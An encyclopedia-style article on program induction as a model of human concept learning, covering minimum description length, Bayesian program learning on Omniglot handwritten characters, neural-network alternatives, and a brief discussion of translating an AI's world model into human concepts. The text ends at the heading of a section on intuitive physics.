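# Program induction models of intuitive theories and one-shot concept learning

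## Programs, Bayesian learning and the problem of translating a machine's knowledge

Program induction is learning by finding a program that explains how the observed data came about. Cognitive scientists use it to model how people, with little apparent effort, learn a new concept from one or a few examples and explain everyday domains such as falling objects or family ties with rules that nobody taught them. The best-known versions treat a handwritten character as the output of a small drawing program, physical intuition as a rough simulation of the scene, and a growing child as a programmer who keeps improving her own code. The idea also interests some artificial intelligence researchers. If people think in such programs, a machine that learned the same way might form concepts that people recognise, and its knowledge might then be easier to put into human terms.

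### Programs as descriptions

A program can describe the data it prints. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of a string of 10,000 binary digits that repeats 0001 from beginning to end. A single line of code can produce it by printing "0001" 2,500 times. The shortest program for a string of fair coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the string, because it can do little more than contain the string and print it. A string with about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no particular order, falls between these cases and can be compressed somewhat. A program much shorter than its output uses a regularity in the data, and anyone who has the program can predict how the data will continue.

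Most everyday data are only partly regular, so modellers use probabilistic programs, which make random choices as they run. The five lines below describe a tug-of-war between two people. They use invented numbers and simplify an example from Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*.

```
ann = normal(50, 10)      # Ann's strength: 50 on average, with some spread
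ben = normal(50, 10)
ann_pull = ann / 2 if flip(0.2) else ann     # one time in five, a lazy pull
ben_pull = ben / 2 if flip(0.2) else ben
print("Ann wins" if ann_pull > ben_pull else "Ben wins")
```

On one run, Ann might have a strength of 57 and Ben a strength of 48, with both trying hard, and Ann wins. On the next run, Ann might have a strength of 61 but pull lazily, and Ben wins. Many runs give a probability distribution over outcomes, which here is an even split.

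The same program also supports reasoning from effects to causes. Suppose someone hears that Ann won. They can run the program many times and throw away every run in which Ben won. In the remaining runs, Ann's average strength is above 50, and Ben was lazy in more than one in five. Goodman and colleagues define inference by this guess-and-check procedure, though working systems mostly use faster methods. Ullman and Tenenbaum (2020), in *Bayesian Models of Conceptual Development*, describe inference as running the program backward. Goodman and colleagues also state a theorem that a small language with random choice can express any probability distribution a computer can calculate.

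### Choosing between two programs

A learner does not usually have the program and must find it from its output. Suppose the numbers 8, 50 and 18 appear, and the learner is considering two candidates:

- The *even-number program* picks n at random from 1 to 64 and prints 2 × n.
- The *double-square program* picks n at random from 1 to 8 and prints 2 × n × n.

Either could have printed all three numbers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives a way to choose:

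P(m | e) = P(e | m) × P(m) / P(e)

Here m is a candidate program and e is the evidence. P(m) is the prior, the probability of the program before the evidence. P(e | m) is the likelihood, the probability that the program would produce the evidence. P(m | e) is the posterior, the probability of the program given the evidence. P(e) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the candidates, and dividing by it makes the posteriors sum to one.

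The even-number program is shorter by one multiplication, so we give it a prior of 16/17 and the double-square program a prior of 1/17. The likelihoods favor the double-square program. The even-number program can print 64 different numbers, each with probability 1/64, while the double-square program can print only eight, each with probability 1/8. For three numbers, the likelihoods are 1/262,144 and 1/512, respectively. Multiplying by the priors makes the double-square program 32 times as probable as the even-number program, with a posterior of about 0.97.

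| Numbers seen | Even-number program: total bits | Double-square program: total bits | Posterior of even-number program | Posterior of double-square program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 14 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 16 | 17 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 8, 50 | 22 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 8, 50, 18 | 28 | 23 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The simpler program is more probable at first but loses its lead at the second number, because a program that draws from 64 numbers would be unlikely to keep producing double squares. If the next number were 10, the double-square program would have a likelihood of zero and be ruled out.

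The columns of bits compare the same programs by description length. Under the best possible code, an object with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to write down, so a program that takes L bits corresponds to a prior proportional to 2 to the power −L. The invented lengths of 10 and 14 bits give the 16-to-1 prior used above. Each number in the data adds log₂ 64 = 6 bits under the even-number program but only 3 under the double-square program. Grünwald writes the total as L(H) + L(D|H), the bits for the hypothesis plus the bits for the data given the hypothesis, where L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H). The program with the smallest total has the highest posterior. Statisticians call choosing programs this way the minimum description length principle. It remains in use, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) restates the two-part code as its starting point for studying neural networks. *Building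 Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* concludes that the principle adds nothing mathematically to the Bayesian framework, but Grünwald thinks it avoids some difficulties of interpretation, especially where the modeller already knows that none of the candidate models is true.

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. This hardly matters for long data, because the shortest programs for the same data in any two general-purpose languages provably differ in length by no more than a fixed constant. Grünwald warns that for short data, the constant can decide which program the learner favors. Suppose the learner's language had a command for squaring, which cut the double-square program from 14 bits to 11. That program would then be the most probable after the single number 8, with a posterior of 0.80. A learner that already has the right commands can therefore learn a new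 concept from one example, which is called one-shot learning. Two learners with different commands can also draw different conclusions from the same example without either making a mistake.

People only approximate Bayes' rule. The rule gives the same posterior whatever order the examples come in, but people's conclusions can depend on the order. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment by Thaker and colleagues in which people saw examples from an unknown category of numbers. People who saw 30, 31 and 33 first tended to settle on numbers around 30 and kept to that even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 followed. When 31 came towards the end instead, people settled on multiples of three and disregarded the 31. Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced the effect with a learner that keeps a limited pool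 of candidate programs and revises them as each number arrives. This is a plausible explanation of the human result too, because nobody can compare all possible programs, and a person who has already dropped the right one may not find it again.

### Concepts and the language they are written in

Rule, Tenenbaum and Piantadosi use "program induction" to mean learning programs that explain how observed data were generated. Their essay *The Child as Hacker* connects it to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1975 argument that people think in a *language of thought*, an inner symbolic language in which complex thoughts consist of simpler parts. Rule and colleagues treat this language as something like a programming language, and learning as writing new expressions in it.

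A *primitive* is a basic operation or symbol from which a learner builds its programs. Rule and colleagues give an example in which the primitives CAUSE, GO and UP combine to form LIFT. They also cite work suggesting that learners add some primitives and discard others over their lifetimes.

Goodman and colleagues define a *concept* as a reusable piece of program. They aim to reconcile psychology's statistical tradition, which explains why some birds seem more typical than others, with its symbolic tradition, which explains how a person can combine familiar concepts into a thought nobody has had before. A piece of probabilistic program can account for both because it yields graded predictions and can be used inside larger programs.

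A *library* is the stock of such pieces that a learner starts with or builds up. Ullman and Tenenbaum propose that evolution equips infants with a small start-up library, including the expectation that one solid object will not pass through another. They argue that a learner that began with no content, only a general ability to search for programs, would take a very long time to find one that explained even fairly simple experience.

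An *intuitive theory* is a set of entities and causal rules that people use, without being taught it, to explain a domain. The tug-of-war program is a tiny example, containing people, strength, effort and a rule that the harder pull wins. The theory isn't specific to Ann, so the same few concepts can apply to a new contestant or, with a small extension, to teams of eight. Like a scientific theory, an intuitive theory extends beyond the observed cases, and people replace it with a better one when the evidence warrants it.

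### What program induction is not

Program induction is most often confused with training a neural network. A network is an arrangement of simple units joined by adjustable numbers, called weights, and ordinary training changes the weights but not the arrangement. Ullman and Tenenbaum compare this to tuning the constants in an existing program without writing any new code. For example, a learner that can print only a × n for each whole number n will never produce 2 × n × n by adjusting a. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) draws a related contrast between solving pattern recognition problems and building causal models that support explanation. The distinction has since become less clear. Piriyakulkij and colleagues use a large language model, which is itself a trained network, to propose candidate programs, each a short English description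 paired with Python code. Bayesian scoring then determines which programs are kept, and those programs, rather than the network's weights, hold what the system has learned about the task.

A learner could also store the examples and judge each new case by its similarity to them, as exemplar models in psychology do. Having stored 8, 50 and 18, such a learner would rate 20 as likely, because it is close to 18, and 128 as unlikely, because it is far from all three. The double-square program excludes 20 and allows 128. A Bayesian learner can also consider a program that quotes its data, which fits perfectly. But that program needs about seven bits to encode each new number up to 128, while the double-square program needs three, so it becomes less probable than the double-square program once the learner has seen enough numbers.

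A person wrote the tug-of-war program, so it is not a product of program induction. Writing down everyday knowledge by hand is slow. Bendiken (2024) notes in *KNOW* that the Cyc project spent decades capturing common sense in explicit form. In program induction, the learner finds the program, but the modeller still does a good deal of work by hand to supply the language and the scoring. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists it as a limitation that people must define the priors and likelihoods, which is not always straightforward. *Fast and flexible* (2021) criticizes the evidence from many experiments, in which researchers generate the test concepts from the same primitives and grammar that they give the model. A close match between the model and people is less impressive when the model could easily express the concepts from the outset.

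### Knowledge that people cannot read off

Translating a machine's knowledge matters in practice when the machine knows more than its users. A *world model* is the part of a system that represents the state of the world and predicts how it changes. The idea goes back at least to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world in their minds and use them to try out actions in advance. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), find that there is currently no consensus on what a world model is. They also distinguish models meant for understanding, which identify the entities and mechanisms in a situation, from models meant for prediction, which generate what comes next. A video generator can produce realistic futures without tracking their hidden causes, so good predictions alone do not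 show that a system represents the world using the same categories as people.

The *ontology* of a mind or machine is the kinds of things, properties and relations it uses to describe the world. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond. The human owner thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The machine might instead record what is at every point in space. Translation is easy in this case, because a short procedure can find the diamond in that record and report which of the owner's descriptions applies.

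An *ontology mismatch* occurs when a machine's world model is not built from the concepts people use, which can make the translation much harder. The machine might represent only atoms where people see solid objects, or predict society from principles that never mention what any individual wants. Christiano and colleagues consider a deep mismatch over physics helpful as an illustration but unlikely. They worry most about messy mismatches, where the machine's internal states are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human concepts and may have no short explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where they did this work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

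Giving people the same data as the machine does not remove the difficulty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem formally and describes a drone that streams its laser range measurements to a human operator. Both receive the same cloud of points. The drone can infer the shapes and distances of nearby objects from it, but the operator cannot interpret it.

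Board games provide real examples of this problem. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which it won. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) reports that the general concept behind the move, if there was one, remains unknown. The paper also describes an experiment in which Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a later program, and taught them to four top grandmasters. This result is evidence that people can learn at least some of a machine's concepts. But it required a special extraction method and elite players, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the players struggled where a new concept conflicted heavily with established ideas of good play.

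Researchers hope that program induction can avoid most of this work by producing machines whose concepts are familiar from the start. If human concepts are short programs written with a human library, then a machine with a similar library, a similar preference for short programs and similar experience should find similar programs. Its world model would have parts that correspond to objects, goals or causes as people understand them, and reading it would be more like reading a colleague's code than decoding millions of weights. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024) similarly calls for AI "thought partners" that people can understand, built around explicit models of the task, the world and the human. In AI safety, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) suggests having language models write world models as probabilistic programs. It says the results may be "interpretable by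 default", provided that the language models were trained on code by human programmers or that something pushes the language they write in towards being interpretable.

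## Handwritten characters learned as drawing programs

The best-known attempt to match human learning with program induction is Bayesian program learning (BPL), a model of handwritten characters that Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum presented in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). Given one picture of an unfamiliar character, BPL finds a small probabilistic program that could have drawn it, then uses the program to recognise the character again or write new versions of it. Handwritten characters are a good test because adults can usually recognise and copy a new one after seeing it once, and because a computer can analyse them stroke by stroke.

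### The Omniglot dataset

The tests use Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets that Lake and colleagues took from the website omniglot.com. The alphabets include Hebrew, Korean and Greek as well as invented scripts, such as one from the television series *Futurama*. Online workers copied the printed characters with a mouse or trackpad, producing 20 handwritten examples of each. Omniglot stores the path of the cursor over time as well as the finished picture, so it includes the order and direction of the strokes.

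Lake and colleagues trained the model on 30 alphabets, containing 964 characters, and tested it only on characters from the other 20. In the tests, the model received only pictures.

### How the program writes a character

BPL distinguishes a *type*, the general recipe for a character such as A, from a *token*, one particular written A. The outline below simplifies Lake and colleagues' two procedures.

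```
# invent a new type of character
choose the number of strokes
for each stroke:
    choose the number of sub-strokes
    choose a primitive for each sub-stroke, given the one before
    choose the exact shape and size of each sub-stroke
    choose how the stroke attaches to earlier strokes

# write one token of that type
for each stroke:
    add motor noise to the shapes and sizes
    place the start of the stroke, with a small error
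    trace the path of the pen
shift and rescale the whole character
turn the path into ink, and the ink into black and white pixels
```

A stroke lasts from the moment the pen touches the page until it lifts. A sub-stroke is a simple movement between two brief pauses. To obtain the primitives, Lake and colleagues cut the training drawings at the pauses and sorted the resulting sub-strokes, about 55,000 in all, into 1,250 groups of similar movements. Each primitive has a direction, so a line drawn downwards differs from the same line drawn upwards. The choice of each primitive depends on the one before it, which lets the model reproduce common sequences such as right angles and repeated movements.

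A *relation* specifies where a new stroke begins. In the training characters, about 50% of strokes began somewhere along an earlier stroke, 11% at the end of one, 5% at the start of one, and 34% at a position independent of earlier strokes. For example, a capital T can be a horizontal stroke followed by a vertical stroke that starts along it. The program stores this attachment instead of a fixed position, so if a writer draws the horizontal stroke lower, the vertical stroke still starts on it.

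The probability of a type, a token and an image together is a product of three factors:

P(ψ, θ, I) = P(ψ) × P(θ | ψ) × P(I | θ)

Here ψ is the type, θ is the token and I is the image. P(ψ), the prior probability of the recipe, is a product of one factor for the number of strokes and further factors for every stroke and every relation, so a character with many strokes or rare movements has a low prior. P(θ | ψ) is the probability that a writer following the recipe makes these movements. P(I | θ) is the probability that the movements produce these pixels. With several examples of the same character, the last two factors appear once for each example.

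Lake and colleagues estimated most of these probabilities by counting in the 30 training alphabets. To estimate the motor noise, they fitted programs to training characters, then refitted them to other examples to see how much the strokes had to change. They call this *learning to learn*, because experience with old characters gives the model expectations about new ones.

### Finding the program behind a picture

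Running a program is easy, but working back from a picture is hard, because the number of ways to trace a character grows exponentially with the number of line segments in it. A *parse* is one such way, a division of the character into strokes with an order and a direction. BPL searches for good parses in four stages:

1. It thins the ink to lines one pixel wide and marks the ends and forks, which turns the character into a small map of paths.
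2. It sends an imaginary pen on random walks over the map until the pen has covered every line. At a fork, the probability of a move falls exponentially with the angle of the turn, so the pen tends to go straight on. Lifting the pen counts as a turn of 45 degrees and retracing a line as a turn of 90 degrees. BPL collects up to 150 of these walks.
3. It cuts the strokes of each walk into sub-strokes, matches them to primitives and ranks the resulting programs by their probability under the prior.
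4. It adjusts the best programs to fit the original pixels, trying other stroke orders and directions and splitting or merging strokes where that improves the score.

The result is a short list of parses, each weighted in proportion to its probability. This list approximates the full posterior, which is intractable to compute. Like the people and models in the number experiments described earlier, BPL works with only a few of the possible programs.

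### One decision worked through

Lake and colleagues report log probabilities of −505, −593, −655, −695 and −723 for the five best parses of one training character. If these are natural logarithms, the gap of 88 between the top two makes the best parse about 10³⁸ times as probable as the second-best, so it has practically all the weight.

To judge whether a new picture shows the same character, BPL keeps the strokes and relations of each parse but readjusts the token, including the exact shapes and positions, to fit the new picture. In slightly simplified form, the score is

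log P(new image | training image) ≈ log Σₖ wₖ × max P(new image | θ) × P(θ | ψₖ)

where wₖ is the weight of parse k and the maximum is over the possible tokens θ. A picture scores well if some parse can reproduce its pixels without stretching the strokes more than a human writer normally would. In the printed example, another drawing of the same character scores −646, while drawings of two different characters score −1276 and −1794. The matching picture wins by 630, a factor of more than 10²⁷⁰.

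Such factors do not measure how confident anyone should be in a decision, since BPL still gets about one in thirty wrong. They are large because the model treats each of the 105 × 105 pixels as independent evidence, and an average advantage of 0.06 per pixel is enough to produce a gap of 630.

The actual test has one new picture and 20 candidate characters, each with a single example. BPL scores every candidate c in both directions:

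score(c) = log P(new image | image c) + log P(image c | new image) − log P(image c)

The second term reverses the comparison by parsing the new picture and refitting its programs to the candidate. The last term corrects for some images being easier to produce than others, whatever the program. With exact inference, the reverse comparison would add nothing, but Lake and colleagues included it because their approximate search worked better with it in pilot tests.

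### The five tasks

In the classification task, all 20 candidates came from the same alphabet, which makes them harder to tell apart. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. Forty people each did one trial from each of ten alphabets and chose wrongly 4.5% of the time. BPL's error rate was 3.3%, compared with 8.0% for a Siamese network, which learns to judge whether two images show the same character, and 13.5% for a convolutional network, the standard type of neural network for images at the time.

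The model's small lead over people amounts to about five errors in 400 trials, which is too few to mean much. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) also calls the measured human error rate an upper bound on the true rate, because participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate.

The other four tasks were *visual Turing tests*. Judges saw work by people beside work by the model and tried to pick out the model's. The identification level is the percentage of correct answers, so 50% means the judges did no better than guessing.

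In the *new examples* task, people and BPL each saw one picture of a character and drew nine more. Lake and colleagues matched the sizes of the drawings and rendered both sets with the same software so that judges could not use ink quality as a clue. Judges correctly identified the machine's drawings 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and only 3 of 48 judges were reliably better than chance.

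Lake and colleagues tested BPL's parses with stroke movies. Judges watched a person and BPL draw the same character, stroke by stroke and at the same speed, and identified the model 59% of the time. When the researchers randomised the order and direction of BPL's strokes, judges identified it 71% of the time.

For *new characters in an alphabet*, the artists saw ten characters from a foreign script and invented another that might belong to it. People had three seconds to draw, because elaborate designs would have revealed which drawings were human. Lake and colleagues added a preference for reuse to BPL for this task. After J strokes, the extended model creates a new stroke with probability α / (J + α) and otherwise copies an earlier one, with common strokes more likely to be copied. If α were 1, the tenth stroke would be a copy nine times out of ten. The copied strokes form a small library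 for that alphabet, a limited version of the library learning in later systems. Judges identified the model 49% of the time.

In the last task, the artists invented new characters without an alphabet as a guide. The plain model had an identification level of 57%, and a version that reused strokes from earlier characters had a level of 51%.

Lake and colleagues also tested BPL with components removed. To remove *compositionality*, the building of characters from parts, they made the model draw every character as one continuous curve. They removed learning to learn at two levels. At the type level, they removed what the model had learned about which shapes, positions and attachments are common. At the token level, they removed what it had learned about how much handwriting varies, and allowed three times the normal variation.

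| Task | Full model | No type knowledge | Wrong token variation | One continuous curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (errors) | 3.3% | 3.5% | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| New examples (identification) | 52% | 54% | 80% | 65% |
| Stroke movies (identification) | 59% | 63% | – | – |
| New characters in an alphabet (identification) | 49% | 69% | – | – |
| New characters, no alphabet (identification) | 51% | 64% | – | 68% |

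Different tasks depend on different components of the model. A version without learned knowledge of which strokes are common classifies characters almost as well as the full model, and its copies are nearly as convincing. Lake and colleagues conclude that a more general notion of parts, found in the image itself, may be enough for classification. The learned set of strokes becomes important only when the model has to invent characters. Accurate recognition is therefore weak evidence for the richer parts of the theory.

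BPL also needed little training. Lake and colleagues retrained it separately on two different sets of five alphabets, which is closer to an ordinary reader's experience. Its classification error rates were 4.3% and 4.0%, against 24.0% and 22.3% for the convolutional network. Its new examples had identification levels of 52% and 57%. This is the strongest result for the model's built-in structure, because it shows that the structure can replace a lot of training data.

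### Similar drawings from different concepts

Lake and colleagues concede that BPL captures less structure in characters than people do. It does not explicitly represent parallel lines, symmetry, or optional parts such as the bar across a 7. Its program for an equals sign would specify two strokes and their positions but would not link their slopes. A person who sees the lines as parallel knows something the program omits, even if both usually draw the sign the same way.

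Lake and colleagues also concede that the causal structure is built in. They, not the model, decided that characters consist of strokes, that strokes consist of sub-strokes and that a pen produces them in order. BPL learns probabilities within this scheme and finds a program for each character, but it could not discover that writing involves a pen. Lake and colleagues suggest that a deeper model might learn the scheme too. Models in this line of work are commonly restricted to one class of concepts. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026), a survey that includes BPL, observes that this restriction makes the search for programs tractable, while a universal representation would have to handle every class.

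Some adjustments also helped the model's output look human. When BPL sampled parses strictly by their probability, it nearly always used the best one, and its new examples varied too little. Lake and colleagues therefore weighted ten parses by rank, which gives the best parse about a third of the total weight. For the two tasks of inventing characters, they corrected the model's output because its characters did not match real ones in overall properties such as how much the strokes overlap. These are reasonable engineering choices, but they mean the judges were not testing the pure Bayesian model.

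The judges could also miss large differences. In one control condition, Lake and colleagues assigned BPL's invented characters to the wrong alphabets, and the identification level was 49%, the same as with the right alphabets. Nine of the 31 judges mentioned similarity of style as a clue, but they disagreed about whether the human or the machine characters would be closer to the examples. Success on this task is therefore weak evidence that BPL has grasped an alphabet's style. A separate classification experiment mentioned by Lake and colleagues is better evidence that BPL captures style about as well as people do.

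A much simpler system has since produced similar results with no strokes at all. Zou and Kurtz (2024), in *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, represent a character as a handful of overlapping clouds of ink. Their system works as follows:

- It fits between six and ten bell-shaped distributions to the positions of the black pixels in one picture.
- It samples new pixels from these distributions to make 500 slightly different versions of the character.
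- It trains a small neural network on the versions, uses the network to generate new shapes between them, and thins the results to clean lines.

The system does not use stroke order, a pen or training on other alphabets, although it starts from ten examples when inventing characters. Twenty judges compared its drawings with people's on three tasks: drawing new examples, inventing new characters for an alphabet and inventing new characters without one. On average, they identified the machine 52.33% of the time, which did not differ reliably from chance. When asked which set was better, they chose the machine's 55.33% of the time.

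The study is small, and its results are compatible with a true identification level as high as about 56%. The system is also much worse at recognising characters, with 29% errors when it chooses among 20 from the same alphabet. But the study shows that a program of pen movements and a set of ink clouds can both produce drawings that judges take for human. A visual Turing test of finished drawings therefore cannot establish how a system represents a character or whether it shares people's concepts. BPL did worst on the stroke movies, which came closer to testing the process behind the drawings.

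### Networks that practise one-shot learning

In their 2019 progress report, Lake and colleagues found that researchers had widely adopted Omniglot but had concentrated on classification. The main advance was *metalearning*, which trains a network across many small tasks to make it better at learning new ones. In each task, or *episode*, the network receives one example of each of several characters and classifies new pictures of them. Training adjusts its weights to improve the answers. The next episode uses different characters or different labels, so memorising the earlier answers doesn't help.

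Many published results came from easier versions of the original task. Some studies chose the candidates from different alphabets, which makes confusions less likely. Many also enlarged the training set by treating rotated characters as new ones. Lake and colleagues retrained one of the best metalearning methods, the prototypical network, to see how much these changes mattered.

| Model | Original task, 30 training alphabets | Original task, 5 training alphabets | Same alphabet, four times as many training characters | Different alphabets, enlarged training set |
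|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | – | – |
| Convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% | – | – |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Recursive cortical network | 7.3% | – | – | – |
| Variational homoencoder | 18.7% | – | – | 4.8% |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | – | 1.5% | 2.5% |

The prototypical network's error rate was 13.7% on the original task and about 30% with five alphabets, much higher than the 4.0% that looks close to BPL's. The attentive recurrent comparator, which compares two images through a series of glimpses, made only 1.5% errors, fewer than BPL or people, but it needed the enlarged training set as well as distorted copies of the images. Networks had thus surpassed human accuracy, but only with far more training than BPL needed.

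Lake and colleagues argue that most people know only one or a few alphabets, so a model of human learning should work with similar experience. A critic could answer that people have years of experience with objects, drawing and movement before they meet a new alphabet, and that BPL's designers built in some equivalent knowledge by hand. The figure of five alphabets may therefore understate what people bring to the task, and it certainly understates what went into BPL. BPL also trained on recordings of pen movements, while the networks in the report trained only on pictures.

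Lake later helped make the case for networks. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, argue that many well-known failures came from training that never rewarded the missing ability. Training a network to sort images into fixed categories does not reward it for learning a new category from one example. Metalearning rewards this ability and gives the network practice at it. They suggest that ordinary training on text does something similar for large language models, because a passage often introduces a new idea and then uses it again.

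Irie and Lake also note that a network that has practised one kind of problem will probably not do well on a very different kind, and that someone usually has to design the episodes. They knew of no successful metalearning model trained on experience like a child's in kind and quantity. That leaves open whether practice could explain how people learn characters so quickly, even if it can explain how a network does.

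A more recent experiment suggests that some of the skill needed to classify characters is very general. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) describes a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, that first learned to match and copy patterns in random numbers. The researchers then froze its internal weights and trained only new input and output layers on Omniglot. The network learned to classify characters among five possibilities. It used features extracted by a separate image network, so this is not one-shot learning from raw pictures. But once good features are available, a network can do much of the task by comparing a new character with stored examples, without a program for drawing it.

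### Programs with networks inside them

*Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (Feinman and Lake, 2021) keeps the drawing program but uses neural networks to learn parts of it. BPL assumes that a character's strokes are largely independent, so characters sampled directly from its prior lack the complexity of real ones. To address this, the new model generates each stroke based on an image of the strokes so far. From that image, one network generates the next stroke's starting point, another generates its path, and a third predicts whether the character is finished. An ordinary drawing routine then adds the new stroke to the image.

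This model learns from the data how strokes fit together, while BPL starts with a list of possible relations. It handled four of the five tasks, all except drawing new characters in the style of an alphabet. Its classification error was 5.7%, or about ten more mistakes than BPL in 400 trials. In the parses that Feinman and Lake display, it varies less than BPL on a character that people all draw the same way and more on one that people draw in several ways. Its strokes sometimes meet untidily because it lacks BPL's strict rules for attaching them. Feinman and Lake thought that many of its drawings could pass as human but left the visual Turing tests for later work.

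*Drawing out of Distribution with Neuro-Symbolic Generative Models* (2022) reports that explicit strokes also help a model generalise to a new dataset. Its model, DooD, learned from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and then generalised to Omniglot's more complex characters. DooD avoids one objection to BPL because it learned without recordings of pen movements, but its designers still had to specify that images consist of strokes.

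Characters are also unusually rigid concepts, since their parts nearly always go together in the same way. Zhou, Feinman and Lake (2024), in *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning*, tested program induction on more varied concepts, using invented "alien figures" made by joining geometric shapes. A concept might be a fixed arrangement of two shapes, any figure that contains a certain shape, or any shape joined to a copy of itself. The last requires a program with a variable, which can stand for a different shape each time.

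In the first experiment, people saw between one and six examples of a concept and decided which other figures belonged to it. The program induction model searched for short programs that could have produced the examples. As with the even-number and double-square programs, it favored concepts that allowed fewer possibilities. Its predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.90 on average. The correlation fell to 0.84 when the model lacked variables and to 0.81 when it lacked the idea of a defining part.

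A similarity-based exemplar model that compared features from an image network reached only 0.58, while one given a written description of each figure's shapes, attachments and orientation reached 0.81. Much of the program model's improvement over the image-based model therefore came from describing the figures in suitable terms, and a smaller part from the programs. The participants also knew which four shapes each figure could contain, and Zhou and colleagues adjusted the model's prior to fit the answers. The experiment is good evidence that people use abstract patterns of parts, but weaker evidence that they would find the same parts unaided.

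In the second experiment, people made a new figure, and the model did not reproduce some of the patterns in their choices. Many people who had seen a figure in three of its four possible orientations produced the fourth, and people who had seen examples using three of the four available shapes tended to use the remaining one. The model treated all the options as equally likely because it assumed that each example was an independent draw from the concept. Some participants also rearranged the parts of the examples into more complex figures, which the model rarely did.

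More surprisingly, people preferred an unused shape when making figures, but when judging them in the first experiment, they were less willing to accept a figure with a shape they had not seen in the examples. If a concept were one program that people run for every purpose, the two experiments should agree better. People who make an example may also be trying to be original or to complete a set, which has nothing to do with what they think belongs to the concept. The concept could then still be a program, but a model would need a separate account of how people choose what to show.

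Zhou and colleagues tried to capture these habits with a model that, like Feinman and Lake's, combines a drawing program with neural networks. They trained it partly on the output of the program induction model and partly on people's figures. The combined model describes what people do more fully, but it doesn't explain why they have these habits, because it learns the habits from human examples.

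### Where networks stand on the five tasks

Networks have clearly improved at drawing since the 2019 report, which found that their new examples often had unclear strokes or varied too much or too little. In *Diversity vs. Recognizability*, Boutin, Singhal and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring whether a model's one-shot drawings are both recognisable as the intended character and different from one another. They found that two older families of image generators failed in opposite ways, though some versions came close to human data.

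*Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) compared more than 1,300 trained models on Omniglot, and a similar number on quick sketches of everyday objects. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture through many small steps, came closest to human drawings, even though they have no built-in model of pen strokes. The measures compare whole collections of drawings, so they don't show how often a judge could tell a machine's drawing from a person's. Some later work also uses an easier split of the data. *Latent Representation Matters* (2024) trained its models on all but three characters from every alphabet, so the test characters came from familiar alphabets, whereas BPL had to handle entirely new ones.

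The table sets the best comparable results beside BPL's.

| Task | BPL | Networks and mixed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 3.3% errors | 1.5% with a much larger training set. With the original set, 7.3% for a network and 5.7% for Feinman and Lake's mixed system |
| Stroke movies | 59% identification | Feinman and Lake's system produces good parses, but they ran no test with judges |
| New examples | 52% identification | Diffusion models come closest to people in recognisability and variety. Zou and Kurtz's system averages 52% over this task and the two below |
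| New characters in an alphabet | 49% identification | Zou and Kurtz's system, as above |
| New characters, no alphabet | 51% identification | Zou and Kurtz's system, as above. Feinman and Lake's system also does this task |

None of these rivals performs all five tasks, which was the original challenge. Zou and Kurtz leave out parsing, and their model is far behind on classification, while Feinman and Lake leave out generating new characters for an alphabet. These gaps partly reflect what researchers have chosen to test, since many treat Omniglot only as a classification benchmark, so they don't show that current networks are unable to do the other tasks.

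The evidence on large general-purpose models is mixed. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Qwen models on one example of each of the 1,623 Omniglot characters. It reports that the models' visual invariance, the ability to treat a shape as the same when its appearance changes, is fragile. Even a model with broad knowledge of writing may therefore recognise an unfamiliar letter less reliably than a person does. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the weakness may have shrunk.

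Networks can also learn directly from pen movements. *PenGPT* (2026) trained a small standard transformer on recorded pen positions from handwriting and drawings. After reading one to three words by a writer who was not in its training data, the model continues in that person's handwriting. It can also imitate handwriting from a photograph, after researchers trace the words and fit a short list of numbers that represents the writer. Imitating handwriting is a different skill from learning a new character. Still, PenGPT learned enough about pen movements from recordings to weaken the case for building the structure of strokes into a model, as BPL's designers did.

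## Intuitive physics as approximate simulation

People can usually tell at a glance whether a pile of plates will topple and roughly where the plates will land. *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposes that people make these judgments with an *intuitive physics engine*, a mental simulator that steps a scene of objects forward in time, approximately and with noise. This proposal treats physical intuition as the output of a program for moving objects, much as Bayesian program learning treats a character as the output of a program for moving a pen.

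The engine is a probabilistic program, but the experiments on it involve no program induction. Researchers write the simulator themselves and compare its output with adults' judgements. This tests whether physical knowledge takes the form of a program that people can run, but not how children acquire that program.

### The parts of the engine

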